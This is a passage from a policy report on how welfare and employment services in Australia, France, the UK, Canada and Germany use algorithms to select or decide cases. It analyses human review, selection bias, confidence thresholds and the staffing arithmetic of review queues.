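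On 26 October 2026, DEWR resumed two of the paused measures, suspensions for refusing work and cancellations for failing to reconnect within four weeks. It expects to resume the others in early 2027, including the cancellations that were unlawful in 985 cases. Shepparton News reports that the secretary, Simon Duggan, told a Senate committee that these were more complex to resume lawfully.

DEWR's *Update on work to return the Targeted Compliance Framework to lawful administration* (2026) had made each restart conditional on processes and IT systems working as intended and within the law. The Antipoverty Centre (2026), a campaign group, says in *Today harsh Centrelink penalties return* that the resumed rules still allow cancellation "without human oversight". This doesn't necessarily contradict DEWR, because DEWR promised to remove automation only where the law requires it, and a cancellation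 can be lawful even if nobody has considered the person's circumstances.

The four-week rule matters more than one might expect from the small number of third-failure cancellations. *Advocacy organisations alarmed by return of Centrelink payment cancellations* (Antipoverty Centre, 2026), a joint statement with other groups, puts cancellations under the resumed powers at more than 80,000 in one year before the pause. If an officer spent 30 minutes checking each one, about as long as a capability assessment takes, 80,000 checks would take 40,000 hours, or about 25 full-time staff each working 1,600 hours a year. DEWR could afford these staff, as it spent about A$1.26 billion on the programme in 2024–25.

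The harder problem is that people reach this stage because they haven't been in contact. Some will have found a job and no longer need the payment, while others may be in hospital or sleeping rough. An officer could first check for recent wages, then spend most of her time trying to reach the people who have none.

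## France and the United Kingdom, where models choose whose file is checked

In Australia, a jobseeker's case goes to a public servant once the jobseeker has collected enough demerits. The French public employment service and the UK's benefits department are instead testing machine-learning models that choose which cases staff review. Both organisations say a person will still decide what happens to anyone's benefit, but that person never sees the cases the model did not select.

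### What happens in a French job-search check

France Travail, the French service, checks whether jobseekers are looking hard enough for work. Assemblée nationale's *Prévenir les abus des ruptures conventionnelles*, a deputy's written question with the labour minister's reply of June 2026, gives the official figures. A separate team has done these checks since 2015, so a jobseeker's own caseworker doesn't carry them out. The team grew from 215 people to 600 by early 2019. It draws some files at random, targets others by national criteria, and takes the rest on referral from the jobseeker's caseworker. The results for 2025 were:

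| Finding | Share of checks | What the team does |
|---|---|---|
| Searching, involved in a career plan, or excused | 63% | Closes the check |
| Discouraged | 22% | Tries to get the search going again |
| Not searching enough | 15% | Imposes a sanction or strikes the person off the register |

France Travail's *Evolutions du contrôle de la recherche d'emploi* (2024), a heavily redacted set of slides released after a freedom-of-information request, describes the safeguards. A jobseeker notified of a failure to meet their obligations has up to ten working days to comment or ask for an interview. The team must give detailed reasons for a negative decision, which the jobseeker can appeal to the decision-maker and then to an administrative court. Under the old rules, a failure sometimes led automatically to removal from the register. Since January 2025, a reform has required staff to consider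 the person's whole situation.

That kind of judgement takes time, and the number of checks is rising. France Travail carried out 523,400 in 2023, according to its *Bilan du contrôle de la recherche d’emploi en 2023* (2024), and 944,000 in 2025, according to the minister. The targets are 1.1 million for 2026 and 1.5 million for 2027. (The digital rights group La Quadrature du Net gives 730,000 for 2025, but its source is a document dated that December, which probably covers only part of the year.) If the team still has 600 people who each work 1,600 hours a year, a check could take an average of 110 minutes in 2023 and 61 in 2025. France Travail plans to reach the target without more staff, which would reduce the average to 38 minutes in 2027.

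### The model that picks files

The main source on the new model is La Quadrature du Net's *France Travail déploie un outil de profilage algorithmique* (2026), which publishes France Travail's presentation of it. The model is a decision tree, which sorts people by a series of questions about their data. France Travail trained it on 60,000 past checks, using 26 facts about each jobseeker. These include education, time on the register, past failures such as a missed appointment, whether they have a CV on the service's website, and whether they are looking for work in a shortage occupation.

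The model divides jobseekers into two groups, which La Quadrature calls "suspicious" and "not suspicious". People in the suspicious group go on a priority list for checks. France Travail hasn't published the rules that separate the groups, so outsiders can't work out whom the model selects most often.

France Travail tested the model on people who had left their last job through a *rupture conventionnelle*, a termination agreed with the employer. According to Clubic's *France Travail veut utiliser l’IA pour profiler des millions de demandeurs d’emploi*, 50.4% of the first 7,000 files selected led to a sanction or more intensive support, compared with 33.2% under the usual methods. KultureGeek's *France Travail teste une IA qui traque les chômeurs* describes these figures as the shares of people checked. Clubic's reading is more plausible, because the deputy's question gives similar results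 for two campaigns in late 2025, in which 21% of people were sanctioned and 32% needed a fresh start, a total of 53%.

The model's advantage may be smaller than it looks, because if the 33.2% covers jobseekers in general, part of the difference could come from the group tested. France Travail could test this by randomly splitting people with such agreements into two halves, then selecting from one with the model and from the other with its usual criteria.

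KultureGeek also reports that the model identified 64% of the past cases that ended in a sanction or renewed support. This figure is hard to interpret without knowing what share of all files the model flagged, since flagging a random 64% would also catch about 64% of those cases.

The model's first version selected too many people with low incomes. France Travail removed the jobseeker's previous daily wage from the model and rebalanced incomes among the selected files. These changes also reduced a bias related to education, although KultureGeek says some of that bias remains.

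### From choosing files to reading them

France Travail has also begun to automate the check itself. La Quadrature warned in 2025 about "robots" that decide whether to close a check. If a robot wrongly closes the check of a discouraged jobseeker, she keeps her benefit but nobody offers her help. Of the people checked in 2025, 22% were discouraged.

*France Travail expérimente une IA générative de contrôle* (La Quadrature du Net, 2026) publishes another internal presentation, from June 2026, which describes a more ambitious project. A generative AI tool would summarise the jobseeker's file, including interview reports, for the checking team and list "points d'attention" (points to look at). At first it wouldn't start checks or contact jobseekers. France Travail expects the time saved to help it reach 1.5 million checks.

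La Quadrature argues that staff would be left only to approve sanctions. France Travail told the news site Mediapart that sanctions will still rest on a caseworker's individual examination of the person's situation (quoted in Bernard, 2026, *France Travail veut utiliser une IA pour surveiller les chômeurs*). Both could be true of different files. A caseworker with 38 minutes can read the summary and some of the documents behind it, but probably not a long file in full. As with Utah's case summaries, she would be most likely to miss something the summary left out, such as a caseworker's note that the jobseeker was ill.

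According to the presentation, the whole process, from selecting people to carrying out the check, is expected to be automated by 2030. La Quadrature adds that changing the model's instructions, perhaps with some extra software, would be enough to let it question jobseekers by email or text message. This is the group's own technical assessment, not an announced plan.

### What the ethics committee can and can't do

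France Travail showed both tools to its AI ethics committee, which was set up in February 2021, when the service was still called Pôle emploi. According to Pôle emploi's *Lancement du comité d'éthique sur l'intelligence artificielle* (2021), the committee consists of independent experts and may issue opinions and recommendations to management. Its advice therefore isn't binding. ActuIA's *Retour sur le comité éthique sur l’intelligence artificielle de Pôle Emploi* reports that four members of Pôle emploi's board also joined. They came from two trade unions, an employers' federation and the labour ministry, so the committee isn't fully external.

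The service also has an ethics charter for AI. ActuIA's *Focus sur la Charte de Pôle Emploi pour une utilisation éthique* says the service has committed to reviewing the charter periodically and setting up the governance and tools needed to comply with it. The service is therefore left to enforce its own charter. La Quadrature says France Travail has refused all its requests for the code of its AI systems, although the service describes its AI as transparent.

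The committee saw the targeting model on 10 December 2025. By then the first 7,000 checks were over and a second campaign of the same size was under way, so its advice came too late for thousands of people. The presentation already included the correction for low incomes, which suggests that France Travail's own tests prompted the correction. Public evidence that the committee's advice has changed any system is hard to find.

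The government voluntarily consulted CNLE (2025), a national council on poverty and social exclusion, about the sanctions themselves. The council warned that the planned decree could increase unequal treatment. In its press pack for a legal challenge to the decree, the charity Secours Catholique (2025) similarly objects that sanctions will differ from one *département* to another. It also argues that an algorithm which assigns people to a support organisation can underestimate their social problems. These people may then have to do at least 15 hours of activities a week that they can't manage, which makes a sanction more likely. A committee that examined only the targeting model would miss this problem.

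An advisory committee could still improve review by specifying what evidence would show that caseworkers examine files properly, recommending that a share of checks remain random, and publishing its opinion before a live test begins. Management should have to answer that opinion in writing. However, the committee can't hire staff or lower the target of 1.5 million checks, and staffing and the target determine how long a caseworker has for each file. Management and the government that sets the target should remain responsible for those choices. Otherwise, they could use the committee's approval to excuse a review that was never feasible.

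Outside scrutiny also needs to continue after a service gives an assurance. La Quadrature du Net's *Fight against algorithmic social control* reports that Pôle emploi once told the group it used algorithms only to detect scams such as identity theft, not to check job searches. That may have been accurate at the time, but it did not commit the service to anything later. In January 2026 the national audit office warned that France Travail's use of AI posed high risks for personal data, transparency and bias, according to 24matins' *France Travail et l'IA des contrôles, pourquoi le sujet crispe* (2026).

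### The Universal Credit trial

Universal Credit is the UK's main benefit for working-age people who are out of work or on a low income. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) already reviews selected claims through its Targeted Case Review programme. In November 2026, IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* reported that the department was testing a machine-learning model to help choose which claims to review.

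The department says its staff will always decide the outcome. It also says Targeted Case Reviews have saved £1.7 billion by preventing incorrect payments. This figure covers the whole programme, so it isn't evidence that the model works. Sarah Healey, the department's top official, said the trial would follow existing safeguards and equality standards, and that the department would consider alternatives if the model didn't perform as expected.

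The Administrative Fairness Lab, a research group, says only 21% of reviews find a payment error. It objects that large-scale reviews cause unnecessary stress and that the department's earlier tools disproportionately flagged older people, disabled people and claimants from outside the UK. In response to demands for openness, the department says it must keep some of the model's criteria confidential to protect the benefit system.

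This is a reasonable argument against publishing every criterion, since some people could use the list to avoid a review. The department could still publish results for each group of claimants, including how many people it reviewed and how many had an error. The model would be performing well if clearly more than 21% of its reviews found an error and no group faced a larger burden. If the rate rose to 30%, 1,000 reviews would find 90 more errors, but 700 people would still go through a review that found no error.

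Unlike France, the UK is adding staff. In October 2026 the government announced 2,000 more anti-fraud specialists for job centres, according to the Department for Work and Pensions' *Government unleashes £1.2 billion crackdown as part of anti-fraud drive*. The department has also begun asking banks to flag accounts where a claimant may no longer meet certain rules. It stresses that a flag doesn't indicate fraud. Staff who receive a file from a model need to be told the same about that file.

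### What UK law counts as human involvement

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 amended the UK's version of the GDPR. A decision now counts as based solely on automated processing if no human is meaningfully involved in taking it. Anyone assessing whether human involvement is meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision rests on profiling. If a significant decision lacks such involvement, the organisation must inform the person and give her the same rights to respond and object as in the EU. Stricter limits apply to decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records. Ministers can also make regulations on what counts as meaningful human involvement.

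The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK data protection regulator, set out what it expects of reviewers in guidance on AI that predates the Act. Reviewers must take an active part in the decision, have the authority and competence to go against the system's recommendation, and consider information besides its output.

A DWP employee who examines a claim and can close the review without changing anything would probably meet this standard. The 21% figure even supports the department on this point, because if staff find no error in about four out of five selected claims, they aren't simply confirming the selection.

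The definition is less helpful to someone who objects to being selected, because it concerns significant decisions and the department can argue that opening a review changes nobody's benefit. If that argument holds, a model could choose every file without anyone checking its choices, and the department would still comply with the law if staff handled the reviews properly.

### What selection does to people

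A check takes up the jobseeker's time and causes worry even if it ends well. If the French results for 2025 also held in 2027, about 945,000 of the 1.5 million checks would concern people who were searching for work, involved in a career plan or excused. Some checks help people. The 22% who were discouraged may have received support they wouldn't otherwise have had.

Suppose Irena lives in France and her record still contains the false bookkeeping qualification. The service might register her as looking for bookkeeping work. If that is a shortage occupation, the model could be more likely to select her for a check, and the caseworker who opened her file would find no applications for bookkeeping jobs. The false entry would have contributed to both the check and the evidence against her.

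The consequences for a jobseeker may be more serious if a service treats selection for a check as suspicion of fraud. Since June 2026, France Travail has been able to suspend benefit for up to three months on serious suspicion of fraud, according to *Fraude au chômage* (Hurlin, 2026). The targeting model predicts whether someone is neglecting their job search, so its output should not count as evidence of fraud.

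Selection by a model can also mean that some groups are checked far more than others. CNAF, the French family benefits fund, uses its own model to choose files. According to Clubic, people on the minimum income benefit RSA made up 13% of recipients in 2024 but 51% of the checks the model selected, while single-parent families made up 16% of recipients and 49% of those checks. These groups may have more errors in their claims, perhaps because their circumstances change often, but even then, many more people in them are checked despite having done nothing wrong. In an amendment published by the Assemblée nationale, Socialist deputies argued that targeting undermines equality and called for the employment service's algorithm to be made public.

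Errors in files that nobody selects for checking go uncorrected. In 2024–25 the DWP overpaid £9.5 billion, but mistakes by public bodies led to £1.2 billion in underpayments, according to the Public Accounts Committee's *DWP warned over extensive new bank account check powers*. Claimants missed out on about £3.7 billion more because they hadn't reported a change in their circumstances, such as a disability that had got worse. A model trained only to find overpayments would miss these underpaid claimants, and its hit rate would not show that it had missed them.

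### How selected cases mislead the next model

The choice of which files to check also affects what a service learns. In a hypothetical example, groups A and B each contain 10,000 jobseekers, of whom 1,000 aren't searching enough. People in group A meet their caseworkers often, and the caseworkers refer 2,000 of them for a check. People in group B use the service online, so nobody refers them.

The caseworkers' suspicions are fairly accurate. Of the 2,000 people referred, 600 (30%) aren't searching enough for work, compared with 400 (5%) of the other 8,000. The service checks 500 of the people referred from group A and 500 picked at random from group B.

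| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| True failure rate | 10% | 10% |
| Failures found in the first 500 checks | 150 (30%) | 50 (10%) |
| Failures found after 1,000 more checks, all in group A | 250 of 1,500 (17%) | 50 of 500 (10%) |

If the service trains a model on the first 1,000 results without recording who was referred, the model learns that people in group A are three times as likely to fail. It therefore selects people in group A for the next 1,000 checks. Because it has no data on which of them aroused suspicion, it chooses more or less at random, and 10% fail.

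The new results lower group A's recorded rate to 17%, which is still higher than group B's. More checks in group A would bring the rate closer to 10%, but on average it would stay above 10% because the first 150 failures remain in the data. The model would keep selecting group A, although the groups are equally compliant.

To correct this, the service could check a random 400 of the 8,000 people in group A whom nobody referred. It should find about 20 failures. It can then weight each result by the chance that the person had of being checked:

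$$\text{estimated failure rate} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\frac{y_i}{p_i}.$$

Here $N$ is the size of the group, the sum runs over everyone checked, $y_i$ is 1 if the check found a failure and 0 if it didn't, and $p_i$ is the person's chance of being checked. In group A, each referred person had a chance of 500 in 2,000, or 0.25, so the 150 failures count as 600. Everyone else had a chance of 0.05, so the 20 failures count as 400. The estimate is 1,000 failures among 10,000 people, which matches the true figure. The method works only if everyone has some chance of being checked, because weighting can't account for people who could never be selected.

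The French figures seem to contain a mistake of this kind. In her question to the minister, the deputy stated that 21% of people who registered after a *rupture conventionnelle* were sanctioned for not searching enough. Her figure comes from two campaigns covering 15,000 people between July and December 2025. These are very probably the campaigns in which France Travail tested its model, since La Quadrature describes two campaigns of about 7,000 checks each on the same group. If so, 21% is the rate among people the model had flagged as suspicious, and the rate among everyone who signed such an agreement could be much lower. The minister nevertheless compared the 21% with the 15% for all checks and concluded that the group has a higher sanction rate.

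France Travail can avoid the mistake fairly easily because it already makes some checks at random. A random sample of 400 people from a group with a 10% failure rate would measure that rate to within about three percentage points. Sampling 20 such groups would take 8,000 checks, or 0.5% of the 2027 target.

Random selection can't correct a caseworker's bias. A caseworker who expects a model-selected file to contain a failure may judge it more harshly and so confirm the prediction. The service should therefore mix random and model-selected files in one list and not tell caseworkers which are which. To measure the effect of labelling files, it could show "selected by the model" on a random half of the files the model chose. If caseworkers sanctioned more people in that half, the label alone would be causing some jobseekers to lose their benefit.

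## A worked escalation queue: which cases, which reviewer, how many staff

France and the UK use models to look for failures and errors by claimants. A service can look for errors in its own system in a similar way, by holding back for review the outputs most likely to be wrong or to do serious harm. Canada and Germany already have rules for sending AI-assisted decisions to a person. Canada's rule depends on how much harm a system could do, while Germany's child-benefit software sorts individual cases by whether it can reach a result.

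### Canada: a person decides above a set level of harm

Canadian federal departments must complete a questionnaire when they start designing an automated decision system, and again before they put it into use. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, updated in May 2026, has 65 risk questions worth up to 169 points. A system's percentage score determines which of four impact levels it falls into.

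| Level | Score | Likely effects of the decision | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0–25% | Little or none, easily reversible and brief | The system may decide alone |
| II | 26–50% | Moderate, likely reversible and short-term | The system may decide alone |
| III | 51–75% | High, difficult to reverse and possibly ongoing | A person must make the final decision |
| IV | 76–100% | Very high, irreversible and perpetual | A person must make the final decision |

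Canada last amended the directive that sets these levels in June 2025, according to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*. The two right-hand columns follow the consultation draft for that amendment, the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024). The 2023 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* already required a person to make the final decision at the higher levels, and the extent of human involvement still depends on the level in the current tool.

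Under the draft, people also take part in quality assurance at levels I and II and can override the system. Departments would have to record overrides, complaints and unexpected effects, and use them to find faults. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* explains that the directive applies even when an officer makes the final decision. Under Article 22 of the GDPR, by contrast, adding an officer can take a system outside the rules.

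The scoring has two weaknesses that an employment service shouldn't copy. First, a department that earns at least 80% of the points for mitigation, such as consulting outsiders or keeping an audit trail, can deduct 15% from its risk score, even though an audit trail doesn't replace the rent money someone has lost. A system with 95 of the 169 points scores 56%, which is level III. The deduction lowers its score to 48%, which is level II, where a human doesn't have to make the final decision. Second, departments that don't know the answer to a question must choose the lowest-scoring option, so an unknown risk counts as a small one. They should know more when they complete the questionnaire again before launch, but until then it would be safer to treat unknown effects as serious.

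The level also applies to the whole system rather than to each case. A program that reads job-search reports might score level II because most reports have no consequences, even though a few lead to someone losing benefits. An employment service therefore needs another rule to identify those few reports.

### Germany: how an unclear certificate reaches a person

The German Federal Employment Agency also pays child benefit, through its family benefits offices. Parents can keep receiving it for a grown-up child who is studying, and they prove this with a certificate from the university. Bundesagentur für Arbeit's *Weisung 201906007 vom 20.06.2019* (2019), an internal instruction, describes what happens when a parent uploads one:

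1. Text recognition turns the image into plain text.
2. A model checks whether the document is a study certificate, whether it comes from a known German university, whether the name matches the child's and whether it covers a current period. It also looks for special cases, such as a semester of leave or part-time study.
3. A program combines these findings with the parent's answers and the data on file, and looks for legal or factual reasons why the case needs closer examination.
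4. If it finds none, it produces a decision proposal, which shows the suggested changes next to the stored data. If it can't reach a decision, it produces a processing note with whatever it has found.
5. Both documents go to the same electronic inbox, called "Kindergeld Online", and a member of staff makes the final decision.

When a certificate is unclear, staff receive a note without a proposed answer. This is good because the employee has to form her own view in the cases where the software is least reliable. For a clear certificate, she can import the proposed data into the file and edit it, or discard the proposal and work as before.

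Staff decided every case, so this was full review with a quicker route for clear documents. It is unclear whether staff still decide every case. *KI Strategie und Anwendungsfälle im Public Sector*, by the agency's chief information officer (Schmitz, 2023), listed the renewal of child benefit among the steps that AI had made it possible to automate. The agency's January 2026 list of its AI systems (Bundesagentur für Arbeit, 2026) describes the reading of study and training certificates as "partial automation or decision support" (in translation), which could mean that some cases are now decided automatically or that staff still decide them all.

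The 2019 arrangements for finding errors were weak. The agency asked, but did not require, employees to send an email when they noticed a misread certificate, and an employee who trusted a wrong reading would not have reported it. The log would also have missed some corrections, because a proposal counted as imported once an employee had transferred the data, even if she then changed half of it.

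### Four reasons to send a case to a person

Canada routes decisions by stakes, so a person reviews those that could do the most harm, however confident the model is. In an employment service, these would include all decisions to cut a payment or accuse someone of fraud. Profiling scores that keep a jobseeker out of a training course probably need review too, because the jobseeker can't easily recover the lost months.

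When a service routes cases by confidence, it sends a human reviewer the outputs that the model scores as uncertain. The German agency plans something similar for its telephone service, where software will answer common questions and pass callers to the responsible department when necessary.

Routing by conflict sends a case to a reviewer when its facts don't fit together, such as when a certificate is in a different name from the child's. This resembles the US condition that a program may decide only when the facts lead to one conclusion. Routing by conflict works only if the program has access to both facts. In the unlawful Swedish sanctions, one agency's records held the missed deadline and another's held the count of benefit days, so no conflict was visible.

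Finally, the jobseeker can ask for a person to review the decision. In the UK, people have a right to human intervention in significant decisions that are solely automated. LOTI and Shoosmiths' *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report by a London public-sector technology body and a law firm, says that the review should be timely, meaningful and competent. Requests can reveal facts missing from the records, but a service can't rely on them alone, because many people don't come forward even when money is at stake, as in Australia's first round of compensation.

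### Where to set a confidence threshold

Suppose a model gives each output a probability $p$ of being correct. The service picks a threshold and sends every output below it to a person. The right threshold depends on the stakes. If a review costs $C$, the reviewer's catch rate is $c$, and an uncaught error does harm $H$, review is worthwhile when

$$(1-p)\,c\,H > C,$$

leaving aside correct outputs that the reviewer changes by mistake. Harm and cost have to be in the same unit, such as minutes of staff time. Take a review of 25 minutes with a catch rate of 80%. If the service considers a wrongly stopped payment as bad as losing 20 hours of staff time, it should review every case where the chance of an error exceeds 2.6%. If it values an unsuitable vacancy suggestion at one hour, the chance of an error has to exceed 52%. A single threshold for both would waste reviews on vacancies or let too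 many wrong payment decisions through.

The calculation is valid only if the model is calibrated, meaning that its stated probabilities match how often it is correct. For example, about 95% of the outputs it rates as 95% likely to be correct should be correct, which means about 100 errors in 2,000 such outputs. If there are 300, the model is overconfident, and a threshold that seemed cautious lets through three times as many errors as planned.

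To test calibration, the service can take a random sample of cases at each level of confidence and have staff decide them without seeing the model's answer. If the model's answer matches the staff decision in only 85% of the cases rated at 95%, the service can treat that rating as 85%. It should repeat the test for different groups, since a model may be calibrated on average but overconfident about people with foreign qualifications. A recession or a change in the law can also make the calibration less accurate.

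Calibration alone doesn't make a model useful for routing. If 4% of a system's outputs are wrong and the model rates every output as 96% likely to be correct, it is perfectly calibrated, but the service can't use those ratings to choose which cases to review. The ratings also need to be lower for doubtful cases than for safe ones.

### Learning to defer

A confidence threshold does not account for whether the reviewer would do any better than the model. A machine-learning method called learning to defer uses past cases to estimate how likely the model and the reviewer each are to be right, and it sends a case to the reviewer when her advantage is large enough to justify her time.

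A threshold and learning to defer can escalate different cases. Suppose a jobseeker has a diploma from a small foreign college. The model is 70% likely to value it correctly, and a reviewer who has never heard of the college is 60% likely to. A threshold of 90% would send the case to the reviewer, but learning to defer would not. Suppose another jobseeker has just lost his flat. The model, which has no data on housing, is 92% likely to choose the right support, and his caseworker is 98% likely to. The threshold would leave this case with the model, but learning to defer would send it to the caseworker if a gain of six percentage points were worth her time.

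This is attractive in principle, but an employment service would have trouble getting the data. It needs many past cases that reviewers decided without seeing the model's output, and the right answer for each. Staff can check a certificate by phoning the university, but they may never know what would have happened if they had decided differently about a training course. The estimates also go out of date when experienced reviewers leave or workloads double.

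The method could also deny a human reviewer to the people whom reviewers judge least accurately. If caseworkers often misjudge jobseekers with a criminal record, the software may learn not to send those cases to caseworkers. That could reduce errors, but it would not correct the caseworkers' bias, and a jobseeker may have information that neither the caseworker nor the model has. Learning to defer should therefore only add to the cases that people review because of the stakes or a request. Document reading seems the best place to try it, since the service can establish the right answer there.

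### The errors that the model is sure about

Suppose a program finds the words "bookkeeping certificate" in Irena's CV and records the qualification with 99% confidence, but Irena wrote that she started the course and didn't finish it. None of the four routing rules sends her case to a reviewer: the output isn't adverse, the confidence is above the 95% threshold, no other record contradicts the output, and Irena doesn't ask for a review because she hasn't seen the entry. Lowering the threshold to 90% would only send fewer cases to a reviewer.

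The service can find such errors only by randomly checking outputs that no rule has flagged. If several sampled CVs contain the same misreading of unfinished courses, it can search old records for similar sentences and add a routing rule for new ones.

### The arithmetic of a queue

In this invented example, a system produces 10,000 outputs a month, and 400 of them are wrong. The service sends 1,500 cases to reviewers and counts each case under only one rule.

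| Why a person sees the case | Cases | Wrong | Minutes each | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adverse decision | 500 | 40 | 30 | 250 |
| Low confidence | 600 | 120 | 20 | 200 |
| Conflicting facts | 300 | 70 | 20 | 100 |
| Jobseeker's request | 100 | 10 | 45 | 75 |
| Total | 1,500 | 240 | 25 on average | 625 |

Only 8% of the adverse decisions are wrong, compared with 20% of the low-confidence cases. A manager who wanted to find the most errors per hour would drop the jobseekers' requests from the queue first and the adverse decisions next, although wrong adverse decisions do the most harm.

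Under full review, a reviewer spends 12 minutes on each output and catches half of the errors. In the queue, she has 25 minutes for each case and catches 80%. The service also checks 5% of the other 8,500 outputs, or 425 cases, at the same depth.

| Form of review | Hours a month | Errors caught | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full review | 2,000 | 200 | 200 |
| Queue | 625 | 192 | 208 |
| Queue and random check | 802 | 198 | 202 |

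The queue and the random check together leave almost the same number of errors as full review and take 60% less time. The catch rates are guesses, since the trials with caseworkers didn't measure them. But a higher catch rate seems reasonable in the queue, where the reviewer has twice as long and finds an error in about one case in six instead of one in 25.

The table leaves out correct outputs that reviewers change by mistake. If reviewers do this to 1% of the correct outputs they see, full review creates 96 new errors and the queue with its random check creates about 17. The queue would then leave fewer errors than full review, as well as taking less time.

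The random check covers one output in 20 and contains eight errors on average, which suggests 160 errors among all 8,500 outputs. Chance alone could put a single month's estimate anywhere from about 50 to 270, but a year of checks narrows the range to about 130 to 190 a month. If reviewers also miss a fifth of the errors in the sample, the estimate will be a fifth too low, so the service should have reviewers decide at least some of these cases without seeing the AI's output.

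### When full review is better

In the example, full review takes about 1,200 more hours than the queue with the random check and catches fewer than two additional errors. Few services would spend that much staff time for so small a gain. Full review compares much better under other assumptions.

| What changes | Errors left, full review | Errors left, queue and check | Extra hours of full review per extra error caught |
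|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 200 | 202 | About 750 |
| The queue contains only 120 of the 400 errors | 200 | 293 | 13 |
| Reviewers in the queue and the check catch only 50% | 200 | 276 | 16 |
| Full review catches 80% | 80 | 202 | 10 |
| Full review takes 4 minutes per output | 200 | 202 | None, as full review takes 135 hours less |

In the middle three rows, the better choice depends on how an error affects the jobseeker. Thirteen hours of staff time seems reasonable for preventing a wrongful loss of benefit, but a lot for preventing a useless vacancy suggestion. In the last row, full review is better by both measures. Four minutes may be enough when the reviewer only compares a date or a name, which could be one reason the German agency had staff look at every certificate.

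Full review also spreads the risk of an uncorrected error more evenly. With a catch rate of 50%, everyone with a wrong output has the same 50% chance of a correction. In the queue, someone whose case a rule has flagged has an 80% chance. Someone like Irena, whose case has no flag, has a 4% chance, which is the 5% chance of being in the random check times the 80% chance that the reviewer notices the error. If the people without a flag belong mainly to one group, such as those who never use the website to update their records, the queue could leave that group worse off even when it corrects as many errors in total as full review.

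### Why a nearly full workload causes long delays

A reviewer who works 1,600 hours a year works about 133 hours a month. Six reviewers work 800 hours a month, two hours less than the queue and random check take, so their backlog would grow every month. Even a service with just enough reviewers to cover the total hours would have long delays, because cases arrive unevenly.

The simplest model of this has a single reviewer who takes cases in order. Cases arrive at random, and the time each one takes varies a lot around an average of $s$. Utilisation, $\rho$, is the share of her working time that the cases take up. A new case finds an average of $L$ others ahead of it, counting the one she is working on, so its total time until completion averages

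$$W = s + Ls.$$

In the long run, $L$ also equals the number of cases that arrive per hour, $\lambda$, times the average time each one spends there, $W$. Since $\lambda s$ is the utilisation, this gives $W = s + \rho W$, or

$$W = \frac{s}{1-\rho}.$$

At 80% utilisation, a case takes five times its handling time, including the wait, and at 95% it takes 20 times. If handling averages 25 minutes, the total rises from about two hours to more than eight, although the reviewer is only slightly busier. This is because she clears backlogs more slowly when she has less free time. If ten hours of work pile up while she is ill, she needs 50 working hours to clear the backlog with 20% of her time free, and 200 with 5% free.

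Several reviewers who share one list do much better, because whoever is free takes the next case. Seven reviewers would be busy for 86% of their time in the example, and eight for 75%. By the standard formula for shared queues, with eight a case would wait less than five minutes on average before someone opened it. A single reviewer at the same utilisation would leave it waiting for about 75 minutes. This is an argument against dividing a small team into several specialised ones unless the special knowledge is worth the delay. (Full review of all 10,000 outputs would need 19 people to keep utilisation below 80%.)

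Waits would be longer than these in a service where everyone's monthly report is due on the same day. If all 1,500 cases arrived at once, eight reviewers would need nearly 12 working days to clear them, even though they would have time to spare over the whole month. The service could avoid most of this delay by staggering jobseekers' deadlines. It could also move the random checks to quiet weeks, since the outputs being checked have already taken effect. This would work only if managers didn't cancel the checks in busy months, when knowing the error rate is most useful.

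### What happens to a case that waits too long

The German instruction requires family benefits offices to handle online requests and open proposals promptly, and to tell parents if a request will take longer. Delay could also hold up a family's later requests, because at first the software couldn't create a new proposal for the family while an earlier one was open.

A notice is the minimum, but the jobseeker also needs to know what will happen to her money. The EDPS recommends "fail-safe" oversight for high-risk processing. In a queue, that should mean the jobseeker is no worse off because of the service's delay. The software should never act on an adverse output merely because nobody has reviewed it in time. Under Australia's four-week rule, by contrast, the software can cancel a payment without anyone considering the person's reason.

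A service could set these defaults:

| Output waiting for review | Default while it waits | When the deadline passes |
|---|---|---|
| Cut or suspension of benefit | The payment continues | The service drops the cut, unless a named person extends the review and gives a reason |
| First payment of benefit | The service asks only for facts that are missing | The service pays a provisional amount |
| Support group | The jobseeker gets the help of the more generous group | She stays in it until someone decides |
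| Vacancy suggestion | The service doesn't send it | It lapses and doesn't count against her |

Before the deadline, the software should alert the reviewer and then offer the case to someone else. It also needs a separate limit for each type of case, because vacancy suggestions may never be reviewed if reviewers always take the most serious case first.

The service will pay some people who aren't eligible, and recovering the money later could put someone who spent it in good faith into debt. The service should explain that a provisional payment may change, and should not recover money that it overpaid only because of its own delay. Someone could try to keep a payment by withholding documents, so the time limit should pause while the service waits for an answer it has properly asked for. Dropping cuts will cost the service money, but it also gives managers a reason to employ enough reviewers.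 They don't have that reason if the jobseeker bears the cost of waiting.

### Four possible reviewers

| Reviewer | Knowledge | Independence | Authority | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The jobseeker's caseworker | May know facts that aren't in the record | Low, as she may have entered the wrong data herself | Usually over support, often not over payments | Low, because she knows the case |
| A second caseworker | Knows the work and the local labour market, but not the person | Moderate, as she has the same manager and targets | The same as the first caseworker's | Moderate, because she has to read the file |
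| A specialist unit | Knows the law and the system's usual errors | High, if it doesn't report to the managers who run the system | Over payments, and ideally over the system too | High, because of training |
| An appeals officer | Hears both sides and sees the evidence | Highest | Can reverse the decision in the case | Highest, and she comes in last |

The caseworker is the best person to resolve conflicting facts, since she may only have to ask the jobseeker one question. Under Dutch guidance from July 2025, reviewers are expected to consider all relevant factors, not just the algorithm's inputs, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*. A caseworker who has met the jobseeker is more likely to know these factors. But if she entered one of the conflicting facts, or the jobseeker is complaining about her, the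 case should go to someone else.

A second caseworker is a good reviewer for low-confidence cases that don't affect a payment, such as a profile close to a cut-off. She can assign the jobseeker to a group before seeing the score, which the first caseworker can't do once she has seen it. Most of these cases need ordinary professional judgement, and caseworkers in different offices can share them to shorten waits.

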